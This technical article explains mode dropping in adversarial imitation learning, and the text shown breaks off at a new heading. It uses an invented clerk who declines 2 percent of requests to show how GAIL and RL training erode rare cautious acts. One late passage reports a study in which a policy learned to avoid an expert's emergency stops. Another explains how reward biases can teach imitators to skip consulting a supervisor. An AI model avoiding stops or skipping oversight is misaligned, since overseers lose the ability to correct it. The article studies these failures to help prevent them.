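# Mode dropping in adversarial imitation and the loss of rare cautious behaviors

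## How adversarial imitation works and what it means to drop a mode

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program, the imitator, to copy the behavior of a demonstrator, which can be a person or another program. The imitator is a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each state of the world. A second model, the discriminator, learns alongside it. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether a state-action pair came from the imitator or the demonstrator. The imitator earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behavior for the demonstrator's.

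Demonstrators often have several distinct ways of behaving, or modes. A driver, for example, may overtake sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. An imitator has dropped a mode if it never produces it, or does so far less often than the demonstrator. Many papers call this mode collapse. The loss can be harmless, since a car that always passes on the left still gets past. Losing a cautious mode, such as hesitating, deferring to someone else or declining, is more worrying because these behaviors lower the risk of harm, though they somewhat reduce task performance. Cautious acts are often rare, many end an episode (declining) or lengthen it (waiting), and a small set of demonstrations may contain none. Any of these three facts could make a cautious act disappear from the imitator's behavior, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

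### Copying actions one at a time

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. It uses the word "demonstrations" only for records of both what the demonstrator encountered and what it did, usually as state-action pairs.

Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to use such records. It treats each pair as an example for supervised learning and adjusts the policy until the recorded action is probable in the recorded state. But errors can compound when the policy runs on its own. Suppose a cloned driving policy errs on 1 percent of time steps. Over 100 steps, it has about a 63 percent chance of making at least one error. That error may put the car where the demonstrator never drove, and more errors follow because the records don't include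 examples from there. In the worst case, one error ruins the rest of the episode. The expected loss then grows with the square of the episode's length, because a longer episode has more steps on which an error can occur and more steps left to ruin after it.

This classical result depends partly on the loss function. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the recorded action. They proved that the performance gap between policy and demonstrator grows only linearly with episode length if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state and the policy uses one set of parameters for all time steps. If the demonstrator acts at random, quadratic growth is in general unavoidable, though they give conditions under which it disappears. A driver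 who sometimes waits and sometimes goes in the same situation acts at random in this sense, so demonstrations with several modes belong to this harder case.

A cloned policy can recover from its mistakes only if corrective actions appear frequently in the training data, according to *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017). One remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the states that the imitator reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced this method, called DAgger, which requires a demonstrator to be available during training.

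### The GAIL loop

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) instead uses a fixed set of records from the demonstrator and lets the imitator practice in the environment. Ho and Ermon presented the algorithm, which repeats five steps, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016).

1. Run the current policy in the environment, usually a simulator, and record the state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator on these pairs and on the demonstrator's. Let D(s,a) be its estimated probability that the pair of state s and action a came from the demonstrator. The training step raises log D on the demonstrator's pairs and log(1 − D) on the imitator's.
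3. Turn the estimate into a reward for each of the imitator's pairs, −log(1 − D). A pair with D = 0.9 earns about 2.3, a pair with D = 0.1 about 0.1.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more probable if a high total reward followed it. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization, a method that limits how far the policy can move in one step.
5. Start again with the new policy.

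Papers define D differently. Ho and Ermon use it for the probability that the pair came from the imitator, as do Li, Song and Ermon (2017) in *InfoGAIL*, which extends GAIL to demonstrations with several modes. Their D is 1 − D in the notation above, and a reader who misses the difference will get every reward backwards. Wang and colleagues define D as above.

What the loop tries to match is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair and counts later steps for less:

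ρ(s,a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, P(sₜ = s) is the chance of being in state s at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so an imitator that matches the demonstrator's measure everywhere has copied its policy. Multiplied by 1 − γ, the measure sums to 1 and becomes an ordinary probability distribution. Write p for the demonstrator's distribution and q for the imitator's. GAIL's objective, up to a constant scale, is then

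min over π, max over D: Σ p log D + Σ q log(1 − D) − λH(π)

The sums run over all state-action pairs. H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and λ sets how much the objective favors randomness. For each pair, p log D + q log(1 − D) is largest at D = p/(p + q). Substituting this value turns the two sums into 2·JS(p,q) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Ho and Ermon leave out the usual factor of one half, so their divergence is twice this one. With a perfect discriminator, the imitator minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its own visits and the demonstrator's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several agents, still states the method in these terms.

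The theory does not specify which reward to use in step 3, but the choice affects how the imitator treats acts it neglects. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe GAIL with the reward log D and observe that it only discourages the imitator from doing something more often than the demonstrator. For acts the imitator does too seldom, this reward levels off near zero. The reward −log(1 − D) has the opposite shape. For a perfect discriminator it equals log(1 + p/q), so it rises as an act becomes too rare in the imitator's behavior. The first reward is always negative and the second always positive, which matters for acts that end or prolong an episode. With either reward, the imitator is rewarded for an act only when it performs it, so once an act has vanished from the practice runs, the policy update has no sample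 of it to reinforce.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid task, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60 percent. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one task, so nothing in the objective favored varied behavior for its own sake. They scored policies on task performance, so a policy could get a perfect score using one gait even if the demonstrator used three.

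### Three measures of a mismatch

Jensen-Shannon divergence is one of many possible targets. Papers on mode dropping mostly compare it with the two directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short. With p for the demonstrator and q for the imitator, as before:

- Forward KL is Σ p log(p/q). It penalizes behavior of the demonstrator that the imitator leaves out, and becomes infinite if the imitator never does something the demonstrator does.
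- Reverse KL is Σ q log(q/p). It penalizes behavior of the imitator that the demonstrator rarely or never shows.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2. It penalizes omissions and inventions alike, and never exceeds log 2.

*f-GAIL* (2020) explains that the two KL formulas differ in which distribution supplies the weights. All three measures are zero when the imitator copies the demonstrator exactly, so the choice among them matters only when an exact copy is not possible. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives the standard example, in which the data form two separate humps and the model can produce only a single bell curve. Minimizing forward KL stretches the curve over both humps and the empty ground between them. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one hump and leaves the other uncovered. Which hump it covers depends on where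 the curve started.

Researchers call the first result mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, but they disagree about which one Jensen-Shannon divergence produces. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) class it with forward KL as mode-covering. Ghasemipour and colleagues put GAIL among the more mode-seeking methods, and Wang and colleagues regard mode seeking as a well-documented result of optimizing Jensen-Shannon divergence. The formula is symmetric in p and q, so it does not determine the result by itself, and the result will depend on what the policy can represent and how training goes. Researchers also disagree about whether mode-covering or mode-seeking is safer, and Ke and colleagues favor mode-seeking.

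The direction of the divergence also does not by itself explain GAIL's success. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared cloning with AIRL, a close relative of GAIL that minimizes reverse KL, and with a variant they built to minimize forward KL. With four demonstrations of a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and the forward version 7,924. Both adversarial methods match the states that the demonstrator visits as well as the actions it takes there, and the results suggest that this explains the gain. The experiment could not show which direction keeps more modes because, as Ghasemipour and colleagues note, that would require tasks in which the demonstrator has several modes.

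### Four failures that look alike

A report that an imitator "collapsed" can mean any of four things.

The imitator may have dropped a mode. For example, the demonstrator might pass on the right in a third of its runs, while the imitator passes on the left in all of them. Confirming this requires knowing how often the demonstrator shows each mode and counting how often each one appears over many runs of the imitator.

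Instead of dropping a mode, an imitator may average several and produce a blend that the demonstrator never shows. Ke and colleagues describe a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. A policy that can represent only a single bell-shaped spread of steering angles learns the angle in between and hits the obstacle. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) links this failure to forward KL. Averaging also lowers the count of passes on the right, so a low count does not prove dropping without a check of what the imitator does instead.

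An imitator can also produce every mode without letting its user choose one. Li and colleagues trained policies on unlabeled demonstrations that traced three different circles. Each policy received a latent code, an extra input meant to select a mode. GAIL learned to draw circular paths, but its codes did not correspond to the three circles. This lack of control can occur even when a policy produces each mode at the right overall frequency.

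Finally, the mode may never have been in the data. If a demonstrator declines in one episode out of a hundred, a set of 50 recorded episodes has a 61 percent chance of containing no refusals. Ho and Ermon identified a version of this problem in their theory, where an imitator that exactly matched a finite sample could never visit a state-action pair missing from it, "simply due to lack of data." Their smoother objective allows the imitator to visit such pairs, but it provides no information about which unseen actions the demonstrator would have taken.

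### From image generators to imitation

Mode collapse was first a problem in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator that compares those images with real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) and warned of "the Helvetica scenario," in which a generator trained too long without an update to the discriminator maps too many different random inputs to the same image.

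In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow considered complete collapse rare and partial collapse common. He suspected that the training procedure was the cause, and argued that the choice of divergence was not. GANs trained to minimize forward KL, which should cover every mode, still settled on a few, and GANs often produced fewer modes than their networks had capacity for, which even reverse KL does not favor. During training, the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the image that the discriminator rates most real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator moves to another, and the cycle can continue without converging. GAIL's policy step has the same weakness when λ is zero, since the surest way to maximize a fixed reward is to repeat whatever earns the most.

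Researchers measured mode dropping on Stacked MNIST, a benchmark that combines three handwritten digits into a number from 0 to 999, which gives 1,000 modes. Early counts vary widely. *PacGAN* (2017) lists about 49 modes for unrolled GANs, in which the generator trains against the discriminator's next few updates. For its own remedy, a discriminator that judges several samples together, it lists all 1,000 in every trial. *AdaGAN* (2017) could not reproduce the problem on its version of the benchmark, where simple GANs generated all 1,000 numbers. The number of missing modes evidently depends on the network and the training details as well as on the adversarial method itself.

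In 2017, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind applied the diagnosis to imitation. They warned that an adversarially trained policy would capture only a subset of the demonstrated behaviors, and that nobody had yet shown that the remedies from image modeling work in control. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, a 2025 survey by Li, Hutter and Krause, still lists mode collapse as a main difficulty, along with discriminator saturation, in which the classifier becomes so confident that its output gives the policy nothing to learn from. Most of the remedies they review for collapse give the policy a latent code or a label for the desired kind of motion.

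Image generators have meanwhile improved a good deal. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode dropping to the classic loss scoring real and generated images separately. A single boundary may then divide the two groups, and the generator can satisfy the loss by moving all its images just across that boundary, wherever they land. The paper's paired loss scores each generated image relative to a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real image. With the same small network and the same penalties on steep changes in the discriminator, the classic loss recovered 693 of the 1,000 modes in Stacked MNIST, and the paired loss recovered all of them. The paper's full model, R3GAN, also recovered all 1,000, while StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier generator, recovered 940.

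On photographs, the gap between adversarial training and other methods has narrowed but not closed. Recall estimates how much of the variety in the real images a generator covers. On small ImageNet images, R3GAN had a recall of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for the older BigGAN-deep and about 0.63 for many diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. Adversarial training therefore does not cause a fixed amount of mode dropping, at least for images of this size.

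The benchmark's 1,000 modes are equally common, whereas cautious behaviors are rare. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) tested an uneven mixture of 60,000 pictures of clothing and 300 pictures of the digit 1. A single GAN generated images close to the digit, so making up only half a percent of the data did not by itself prevent a mode from being reached. However, an image generator receives gradients from the discriminator that show how to change each picture, while a policy in GAIL receives only a numerical score for what it tried.

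### Two kinds of cautious behavior

A driver turning across traffic sometimes takes a four-second gap and sometimes waits. The same driver brakes every time a child runs into the road, which happens perhaps once in years of driving. Both behaviors are cautious, and both may be rare in the records, but for different reasons. A state-action pair's share of the demonstrator's behavior is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action in that state. If she waits one time in a hundred in a situation that makes up a tenth of her driving, that wait has a share of 0.001. An action she always takes in a situation that makes up a thousandth of her driving has the same share, so the discriminator gets equally few examples of each.

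The wait and the braking can disappear in different ways. A policy that always takes the most likely action never waits, but it still brakes when a child is in the road, because braking is the most likely action there. If an imitator fails to brake, there must be another cause. The records may hold too few such moments, the network may treat the child as it treats an empty road, or the imitator may never meet a child during practice and so never earn a reward for stopping. The remedies also differ, because a latent code that switches between waiting and going could be useful, but braking for a child should not be switchable. Testing for the wait means comparing frequencies over many runs, while the braking can be tested by running the imitator in a scene with a child in the road.

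Whether an act looks like a response to a rare situation or an arbitrary choice depends on what the imitator can observe. Li and colleagues note in the InfoGAIL paper that the same person may decide differently in the same situation, and that factors missing from the simulation can shape what a demonstrator does. Suppose the driver waited because she saw a cyclist whom the camera missed. Her wait was the one correct response to a rare situation, but in the records it looks like an arbitrary choice at an ordinary gap. An imitator that relies on that camera can learn at most how often to wait at such gaps, because it cannot see the cyclists that make waiting correct.

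## A worked case: a clerk who declines two requests in a hundred

An invented example can show how large each of these effects is. A clerk in a payments office receives requests to release money, handles 98 percent of them and declines the other 2 percent. Each request is one episode, and an imitator learns the job with GAIL from records of the clerk's work. The figures follow by arithmetic from the 2 percent and a few assumptions stated along the way. All logarithms are natural, so divergences are in nats.

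At first, nothing in the records explains why the clerk declines a particular request, so the refusals look like random choices.

### Refusals missing from the records

If the office has records of 25 requests, there is a 60 percent chance (0.98²⁵) that they include no refusals, a 31 percent chance that they include exactly one, and a 9 percent chance that they include two or more. One refusal in 25 is a rate of 4 percent, so a refusal rate calculated from these records will be either zero or at least twice the true rate. The office would need 149 records for a 95 percent chance of including at least one refusal.

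If the records contain no refusals, a well-trained discriminator learns that only the imitator declines. D, its estimate of the probability that an action came from the clerk, falls toward zero for refusals. The reward −log(1 − D) is then close to zero for a refusal, and the reward log D is a large penalty, so training removes any refusals the imitator tries. A different divergence would not help, because the records don't show that the clerk ever declines. Robot demonstrations have the same gap. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) lists the omission of rare recovery behaviors among the usual limits of cloned policies.

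From here on, assume that the records are unlimited and the discriminator knows the clerk's true frequencies.

### The penalty for never declining

For now, let handling and declining each take one step. The clerk's distribution over the two acts is (0.98, 0.02), and that of an imitator that never declines is (1, 0). The average of the two is (0.99, 0.01), so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

½ [0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.01)] + ½ ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0070

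Dropping every refusal therefore carries a penalty of 1 percent of the maximum, which is ln 2. For any rare act with frequency p, the penalty for dropping it is about ½ ln 2 times p, or 0.35p.

Reverse KL is ln(1/0.98), or 0.020, because the imitator handles every request while the clerk handles 98 percent of them. Ke and colleagues note that reverse KL has no explicit penalty for leaving out part of the demonstrator's behavior. Forward KL is infinite because it includes the term 0.02 ln(0.02/0). Behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss minimizes forward KL, so a cloned policy cannot give zero probability to a refusal that appears in its records.

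The discriminator's best strategy is to label every refusal as the clerk's and everything else as the imitator's. This is correct for 2 percent of the clerk's acts and all of the imitator's, an average of 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A neural network trained on small, noisy batches could easily fail to detect so slight a difference.

The penalty also doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose the clerk ends 20 percent of letters with "Kind regards" and the rest with "Yours sincerely." An imitator that always writes "Yours sincerely" has a divergence of 0.075 on this choice, almost eleven times the penalty for dropping the refusals. Yet the choice of sign-off loses nobody any money, while a payment that should have been stopped may never be recovered. CVaR, the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst runs, would reflect this difference, but GAIL's objective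 has no term for it.

### A warning on the screen

In a variation of this case, a fraud warning appears with 2 percent of requests, and the clerk declines exactly those requests because of it. The imitator can also see the warning. If it still handles every request, it now not only omits the clerk's refusals but also releases payments despite a warning, which the clerk never does.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence doubles to 0.02 ln 2, or 0.014, because the missing refusals and the unwanted payments each contribute 0.007. Reverse KL becomes infinite because the imitator now produces a state-action pair that the clerk never produces. The best discriminator is still right only 51 percent of the time overall, but it makes no errors on requests that carry a warning.

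Another imitator might match the clerk's refusal rate but decline a random 2 percent of requests, whether or not a warning appears. Counting refusals would not reveal this error. The imitator's Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.020, worse than that of one that never declines, because it refuses legitimate requests and releases 98 percent of the suspicious ones. Forward KL ranks the random imitator as the better of the two.

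| Clerk and imitator | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Best discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visible reason; imitator never declines | 0.007 | 0.020 | infinite | 51% |
| Visible warning; imitator never declines | 0.014 | infinite | infinite | 51% |
| Visible warning; imitator declines 2% at random | 0.020 | infinite | 0.098 | 52% |

A training algorithm only estimates divergences from samples, so even an infinite penalty does not give complete protection. A batch with no warnings contains no evidence of the mistake, whichever divergence the algorithm uses.

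### Why a vanished act rarely comes back

For the clerk without warnings, let q be the imitator's probability of declining a request, and suppose each training batch contains 64 requests. When q is at the correct rate of 2 percent, a batch has a 27 percent chance of containing no refusals.

The size of the update shrinks as well. A softmax policy gives each act an adjustable score, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. With two acts, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit for declining is

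q(1 − q) × (reward for declining − reward for handling)

The factor q appears because, as noted earlier, an act earns reward only when the policy performs it. With the reward −log(1 − D) and a perfect discriminator, declining earns ln(1 + 0.02/q). This reward grows only logarithmically as q falls, so its product with q goes to zero.

| Imitator's refusal rate q | Reward for declining | Lead over handling | Gradient | Batches without a refusal |
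|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.0046 | 73% |
| 0.2% | 2.40 | 1.71 | 0.0034 | 88% |
| 0.02% | 4.62 | 3.93 | 0.0008 | 99% |
| 0.002% | 6.91 | 6.23 | 0.0001 | 99.9% |

At 2 percent the gradient is zero because the imitator already matches the clerk. Below that rate it always points toward more refusals, but it becomes too weak to matter as refusals get rarer. The reward log D does worse, because it rewards declining only about 0.7 more than complying, however rare refusals get. At a refusal rate of 0.02 percent, its gradient is less than a fifth of the gradient in the table.

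When the warning is visible, q in the formula is the refusal rate on requests that carry one. An imitator that starts by declining half of these requests has a q(1 − q) of 0.25, the largest possible value. It will probably learn to decline them before its refusals become rare, even though only about one request in 50 carries a warning. The danger is greater for an imitator that has first learned to handle every request and treats those with a warning like any other.

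Researchers have studied the same problem in language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer and all correct answers earn the same reward. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the vanishing-gradient result. If the advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than expected, never exceed B in size, then the average size of the update to a mode's logit is at most 2Bq(1 − q), where q is the mode's probability. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) put the danger at probabilities well below 1/K, where an act usually goes unsampled in a batch of K and cannot recover. For a batch of 64, 1/K is 1.6 percent, so the clerk's refusals, at 2 percent, start just above it.

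A larger batch does not always help. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to one question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. It learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. In *F-GRPO* (2026), Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues derived the chance that a group of N answers produces an update but contains no example of a given rare correct approach:

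(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Here μ is the model's chance of a correct answer and τ is its chance of the rare approach. For μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the formula gives 48 percent for groups of 2, 84 percent for groups of 8 and 27 percent for groups of 64. Medium groups do the most damage because very small groups often produce no update, which leaves the rare approach unchanged, and large groups usually include it. When the average reward is positive, the update also lowers the logits of unsampled actions. Plyusov and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. Total probability on correct actions rose at every group size, but at medium sizes it concentrated on few of them.

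Extra training is therefore an unreliable fix for mode dropping. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave their models 50 percent more fresh samples, either by training longer or by enlarging each group from 16 to 24 samples. They measured variety as the chance that two correct answers to a question use different solutions. This was 0.004 after ordinary training, 0.013 after the longer run and 0.008 with the larger groups. Their own method stores one correct example of each solution the model has found and keeps training the model to reproduce all of them equally. It raised variety to 0.376 and the share of questions answered correctly within eight attempts from 44 to 75 percent. When a stored mode has almost vanished, the push from training on the stored examples approaches a fixed positive size, so the model no longer has to rediscover the mode by chance.

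An imitator has such examples from the start if its records include refusals. Rehearsing them directly would amount to adding some behavioral cloning to GAIL. But rehearsing refusals and approvals equally would pull the imitator toward declining half of all requests, as would a latent code with two equally likely values if each value selected one act.

The closest imitation experiment is discouraging, but it does not test whether this kind of training preserves rare acts. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with different design choices. Mixing demonstrations into the data for policy updates brought only very minor gains, and starting from a cloned policy helped little more in most environments. But the discriminator assigned rewards to the demonstrations in the mix, whereas d'Aliberti and colleagues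 trained on their examples directly. The agents' scores also measured task performance, so a rare act could have survived without raising the scores.

### The 2026 result on expected return

Most explanations of mode collapse in reinforcement learning blame poor exploration or weak regularization. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the goal of maximizing expected return itself. They consider a softmax policy that picks one of several outcomes and receives a fixed reward for each. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, here its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Under idealized training, with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise, they prove that

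d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability. If two outcomes are equally good and both better than average, the more common one gets the larger update, which makes it even more common.

The equation gives no drift for a clerk with only two acts and equal rewards, because neither act is better than average. Adding a third, worse outcome causes drift. Suppose a new imitator handles 68 percent of requests properly, botches 30 percent and declines 2 percent, with a reward of 1 for proper handling or declining and 0 for botching. Solving the equations shows that by the time it botches only 1 percent of requests, it declines 0.46 percent, and by the time it botches 0.1 percent, it declines 0.15 percent. The imitator loses most of its refusals while learning to avoid botching, even though declining always earns as much as proper handling.

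Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected return, and that entropy bonuses or a penalty for leaving a reference policy can only oppose it, but this goes further than the theorem. Once every remaining outcome earns the same reward, a varied policy and a collapsed one have the same expected return. Both d'Aliberti and colleagues and Lochab and colleagues therefore attribute collapse to the combination of an objective that doesn't favor either policy and the way training proceeds. In a small simulation, Lochab and colleagues started a policy with equal probabilities on all correct answers, and GRPO still collapsed onto one of them, determined by chance differences between samples. An earlier post by TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had also pointed to the update. They proposed a variant that changes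 the policy by only a fixed amount from its starting point, and reported mixed results outside lookup-table policies.

Regularization also changes the objective, so a theorem about pure expected return does not settle what it can do. With a KL penalty toward a reference policy, the best policy gives every act a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference policy) × exp(reward/β)

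where β is the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this formula to prove that the optimum keeps every act above zero if the reference policy does. An entropy bonus has the same effect, since it corresponds to a reference policy that chooses all acts equally often.

A probability above zero can still be very low. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with equal rewards the formula preserves the ratio between two acts, so it never makes a rare act relatively more common. When rewards differ, even a small gap can change that ratio greatly. If a reference policy declines 2 percent of requests and declining earns 0.1 less than handling, the best policy declines 0.7 percent of requests at β = 0.1 and about one in a million at β = 0.01. The paper describes 0.001 as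 a commonly used value of β. At that value, the same gap lowers the odds of declining by a factor of about 10⁴³, so the policy has in practice dropped the act.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. This cancels the multiplier in the theorem, and the policy converges to choosing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the rewards are the clerk's frequencies, 0.98 and 0.02, the gradient on the logit for declining becomes 0.02 − q. At a refusal rate of 0.02 percent, this is about 25 times the GAIL gradient in the table, and it does not vanish as q nears zero.

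They tested the method as an addition to GRPO. On HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with a known set of valid answers, the share of valid answers that a trained language model could produce rose from 16 to 44 percent for finding causal graphs that fit some observations, from 32 to 90 percent for reconstructing stacks of blocks from a top view, and from 10 to 61 percent for finding logical expressions. In a drug-design task, the number of distinct, high-scoring molecules rose from 5,695 to 7,371, and from 418 to 1,580 with a stricter threshold. The benefit was smaller on an artificial grid, where the distance from the target distribution fell by almost nine tenths in two dimensions but by less than a third in four.

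One of their tests resembles the clerk's situation. Two outcomes had the same reward, but 35 different paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, then reached the first nearly 100 percent of the time, despite an entropy bonus. The scaled version kept reaching both at similar rates. The clerk has many ways to handle a request and few ways to decline one, so declining may start at a disadvantage even when the reward doesn't disfavor it.

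The method would not transfer directly to GAIL. It estimates probabilities from the current group of samples, so it cannot scale up the reward for refusals in a batch that contains none. Sinha and colleagues analyzed only rewards given at the end of an episode, and say the method does not directly apply to algorithms that learn a critic, a model that predicts future reward. GAIL rewards every step, and many versions use a critic. The theorem also assumes fixed rewards, while a discriminator that is updated to track the imitator raises the reward for neglected acts. The theorem therefore fits GAIL best during a policy update, when the discriminator is fixed.

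### Acts that end an episode early

So far, handling and declining a request have each taken one step. Suppose handling now takes ten steps, including opening the file, checking the account and sending the money, while declining still takes one. We ignore discounting for simplicity.

This makes refusals rarer in the discriminator's training data. The occupancy measure counts steps, and 100 requests now produce 980 handling steps and 2 refusals. Refusals make up only 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs, even though the clerk refuses 2 percent of requests. The Jensen-Shannon divergence caused by dropping them falls from 0.007 to 0.0007.

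The reward creates a larger problem. If an imitator already copies the clerk perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, and D is 0.5 everywhere. Each step then earns −log(1 − 0.5), or 0.69. Handling a request earns 6.93 in total and declining earns 0.69, so the imitator can raise its reward by declining less often than the clerk does. At a refusal rate of 2 percent, the gradient against declining is 0.12, more than 25 times as strong as any gradient toward declining in the earlier table.

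The discriminator rewards each refusal more as the imitator's refusals become rarer, but a refusal's single step has to earn as much as the ten steps of fulfilling a request. With a perfect discriminator trained on equal numbers of pairs from the clerk and the imitator, the two acts earn the same total only when the imitator declines about one request in 50,000, compared with the clerk's one in 50.

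With the reward log D, every step scores −0.69, which reverses the bias. Handling a request scores −6.93 and declining it scores −0.69, so the imitator gains by ending the episode early. The same calculation puts the balance at a refusal rate of 83 percent. But this reward discourages caution that takes time. If the clerk sometimes consults a supervisor, which adds ten steps, those requests score −13.86, and the imitator will learn to skip the consultation. The positive reward favors waiting over declining and the negative one does the opposite, so neither protects both kinds of caution.

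These results seem to contradict the theory that GAIL minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Orsini and colleagues point out that the link between each reward and a divergence assumes that all episodes have the same length.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this bias and traced it to the learning algorithm's hidden assumption that every step after an episode ends earns zero reward. Ending an episode therefore looks worse than continuing when rewards are positive, and better when they are negative.

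Their illustration has two states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from the first state to the second, then to the goal. An imitator could instead return from the second state to the first before finishing, like a clerk who closes a file and opens it again. The discriminator gives the backward step a reward near zero because the demonstrator never takes it. But the detour lets the imitator repeat the first step, which is rewarded because it matches the demonstrator's. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the best possible discriminator, the detour earns 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the direct route.

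The bias can even be mistaken for skill. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They used an untrained discriminator fixed at 0.5, so the reward contained no information about the demonstrations. The policy still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than behavioral cloning, because the robot collects more of any constant positive reward by staying upright longer. On tasks that a robot arm had to finish quickly, such as reaching for a block, the same reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations.

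A third reward, log D − log(1 − D), comes from AIRL, a relative of GAIL. It is zero when D is 0.5, so a perfect imitator of the clerk has no reason to change its refusal rate. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily recognizes the imitator. If D is 0.1 everywhere, each step scores −2.20, so handling a request totals −22.0 and declining totals −2.2. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with this reward commonly learn to end episodes early instead of imitating. The clerk's imitator would therefore decline far too often at first.

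### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

The solution in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to stop treating the end of an episode as worth zero. After the last step, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. The discriminator sees this state in both the demonstrations and the imitator's episodes, and learns a reward for it as for any other. With r(absorbing) as that reward, the return from the last step becomes

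r(last step) + γ · r(absorbing)/(1 − γ)

For a perfect imitator of the clerk, D is 0.5 in the absorbing state too, so every step earns a reward of 0.69 forever. With γ = 0.99, handling and declining each have a discounted total of 69.3, so the imitator no longer gains by declining less often. In practice, Kostrikov and colleagues had the critic learn the value of the absorbing state step by step, because the closed formula was much less stable. Their agents then quickly learned the robot-arm tasks that agents trained with the unmodified reward had failed to learn.

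Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect on a much larger scale. Five of their ten tasks had episodes of varying length, and in these tasks longer episodes went with better behavior. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these five tasks, which they attribute largely to the bias. The advantage disappeared when they added absorbing states. A method can therefore score well on such benchmarks because of a bias that would make the clerk's imitator stop declining.

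*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that adding absorbing states turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires extra code around the environment. Absorbing states also cannot supply refusals that are missing from the records, and they do not help an imitator that has already stopped trying to decline.

The bias is easy to reintroduce. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a policy trained under an expert who can trigger an emergency stop. When each stop counted as the end of the episode, the policy learned to avoid stops because they cut off future reward, even though their own reward was always zero. Avoiding that loss outweighed everything else, and the policy's success rate collapsed. Counting stops as truncations fixed this, because the episode still breaks off but the critic includes the value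 of the state that would have come next. A clerk's imitator that hands a difficult request to a supervisor needs similar treatment if the handover ends its episode.

### With unlimited data, capacity and training

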